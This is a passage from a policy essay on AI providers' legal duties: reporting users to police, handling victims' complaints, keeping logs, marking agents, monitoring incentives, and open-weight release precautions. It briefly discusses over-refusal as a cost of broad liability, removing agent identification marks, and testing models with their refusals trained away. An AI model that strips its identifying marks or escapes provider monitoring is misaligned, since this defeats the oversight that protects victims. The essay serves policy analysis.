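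One case shows both the value and the danger of reporting users to the police. In March 2026, a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her in a gym parking lot. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). His lawyer said he did not own the guns he had claimed to have bought.

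In Brazil, police held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI reported conversations in which he had allegedly planned to kill his eight-year-old son. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his client's guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could show that he was playing a role, or that the chatbot had encouraged him. A provider has an interest in leaving out its model's replies, so any legal duty to report should cover both sides of the conversation.

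*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how Anthropic also reports users, in this case a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the company made two such reports within six weeks, one of them over alleged threats against its own chief executive, and has published no threshold for making them. A published threshold would make it easier to check that a threat against a stranger gets the same attention as one against the chief executive.

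Police usually cannot request a user's data before the provider alerts them, because they do not know whom to ask about. They sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

A mistaken report can send armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis, and fear of being reported may stop people from confiding violent thoughts they would never act on. These risks are a reason to reserve police reports for serious threats to life and to close the account in other cases. The Tarasoff rule allows for that choice.

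### Answering victims

A duty to investigate credible complaints would mean little if victims had no way to file them, and a victim without an account cannot use a report button inside an app. A hacked clinic or a stalked woman needs a public form that asks for information victims are likely to have, such as a false document, the suspect's name, or the time and network address of a break-in. Staff can then search the provider's records for a match.

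The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, shows that a short deadline is possible. It requires websites that host users' posts to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The law does not cover false clinical reports or hacking.

AI providers should have a similar deadline for deciding on a complaint, because an acknowledgment like the one Doe says she received is not enough. The provider could tell a victim whether it had acted against the account without revealing what the user wrote. Since some complaints will be false, staff should look for supporting evidence before imposing a lasting ban, and the user should be able to appeal.

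Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require social media services to provide tools for flagging harmful content and to preserve some of that content, according to the bill's headings on the Parliament of Canada website. For chatbots, Parliament's summary lists measures to counter harmful output and intervene in a crisis. A stalking victim needs a way to complain to a chatbot company at least as much as to a social network.

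Even a prompt reply is of little use if the records are gone. Anthropic deletes most of the data it keeps on its strongest models after 30 days. If the clinic's March burglary happened on the 1st, the logs could have been gone before the clinic complained in April. Keeping every conversation for years would solve this but would expose honest customers to leaks and subpoenas. A better compromise would be to keep, for a year or more, a short record of which outside systems an agent contacted, and to preserve the full conversation once a credible complaint or serious alert arrives. American courts can already penalize a company that destroys evidence when it should expect a lawsuit.

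The clinic also has to find out which company to contact. An agent can carry an identifying mark, much as a car carries a license plate. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, added a cryptographic signature to its web requests so that a site could confirm their source. A mark could also include a changing code that only the provider can match to an account, so that a victim could report the code without learning who the user was.

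Marks work best when the agent runs on the provider's servers. Claude Code usually runs on the customer's machine, where an attacker can remove the marks. Website operators may also use marks to block agents they dislike, including ones shopping on behalf of honest customers. For attacks that come from a user's machine, the record of contacted systems would probably help more, because the clinic could send its network address to the major providers and ask each to search its records for that address.

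### The incentive not to look

If a duty begins only when a provider knows about a danger, the provider can avoid the duty by not finding out. American law on child abuse images has this weakness, because online services must report the images they become aware of but do not have to search for them. In 2023, Apple made 267 reports and Meta made more than 30 million. Encryption and differences between their services explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

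The law has not stopped every company from looking. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. But companies may be less willing to search for violent talk, because most of it is legal and ambiguous, whereas known abuse images are a crime to possess and can be recognized by software.

Negligence law already corrects part of this problem, because a jury can find that a reasonable company would have looked. Legislators could go further and require a minimum level of monitoring for hosted agents with dangerous abilities, checked by an outside auditor. They could also protect companies that look in good faith, perhaps by presuming that a provider acted with reasonable care if it reviewed an alert promptly and recorded its reasons. Victims could defeat the presumption by showing, for example, that executives had ignored their own experts.

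Large penalties for missing a threat encourage companies to over-report. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, a commentary in The Epoch Times, argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would push AI companies to monitor more conversations and report more of them to the police. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* appears to read the bill as imposing no general duty to search for harmful content, which may reduce that pressure. According to McCarthy Tétrault, the bill would also require companies to describe any procedures they have for alerting police and publish how often they do so. The bill was still a proposal in October, when the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) statement listed privacy and free expression among the rights it could affect. Fining companies for having no workable procedure, or for ignoring the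 one they have, would encourage less over-reporting than fining them for each attack they failed to predict.

Broad liability also encourages providers to refuse too much, because an injured stranger may sue, while a security tester whom the agent wrongly turns away has no claim worth bringing. But the tester can switch providers, and Anthropic's quick changes to Fable 5 suggest that customer complaints have some effect. This pressure doesn't work when every provider imposes the same limit, and it doesn't protect someone whom a provider wrongly reports to the police.

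In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and would give users it believes are under 18 less practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. These limits may well be justified for teenagers, but historians will also get less detail. Courts applying negligence law already weigh the loss of lawful uses against a precaution's benefits. Legislators could make that loss easier to see by requiring providers to publish how often they block harmless requests and how many bans they reverse on appeal.

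Publishing a test can increase a company's legal risk, because the test can show that the company knew about a danger. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. He doubts that changing liability rules alone can fix the problem, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to make sure that developers investigate properly.

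A 2005 federal law partly solves this problem for American hospitals. Analyses of medical errors that hospitals prepare for approved safety organizations are largely off limits in lawsuits, but patients' original medical records are not. A similar law for AI could protect a provider's analysis of what went wrong while leaving its logs, alerts, complaints and decisions available to victims. Judges would have to stop providers from shielding other records by labeling them analyses.

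Mandatory disclosure would also help, since a company could not gain by keeping quiet. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to particular measures. A law could require companies to report the number of alerts, human reviews, bans, returning users and police reports, along with the average time they take to answer a victim.

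### What an open-weight provider can do

Nearly all of these safeguards depend on the provider running the model, so an open-weight provider has to take its precautions before release.

A reasonable provider would test the model as attackers are likely to use it, with the refusals trained away. OpenAI did something like this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking, then compared that version with OpenAI's hosted models and other open models. The comparison with other open models matters for causation, because a new release adds little danger if attackers can already download something equally capable.

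The provider can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. In a 2025 experiment, researchers filtered out text related to biological weapons, and the resulting model resisted extensive attempts to teach it the subject afterward. It could still use such information if someone included it in a request. Filtering is much less promising against hacking, because a model that can repair code can usually also find flaws in it.

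Delaying the release of a new model's weights may be the most useful safeguard against computer break-ins. A provider could first offer the model only as a hosted service for several months, study how people misuse it, and let defenders use it to fix their software. Lawful users who need their own copy would have to wait, and a competitor might publish first. If tests show that the model would make serious attacks much easier even after the delay, reasonable care could require the provider to publish a less capable version or keep the weights private.
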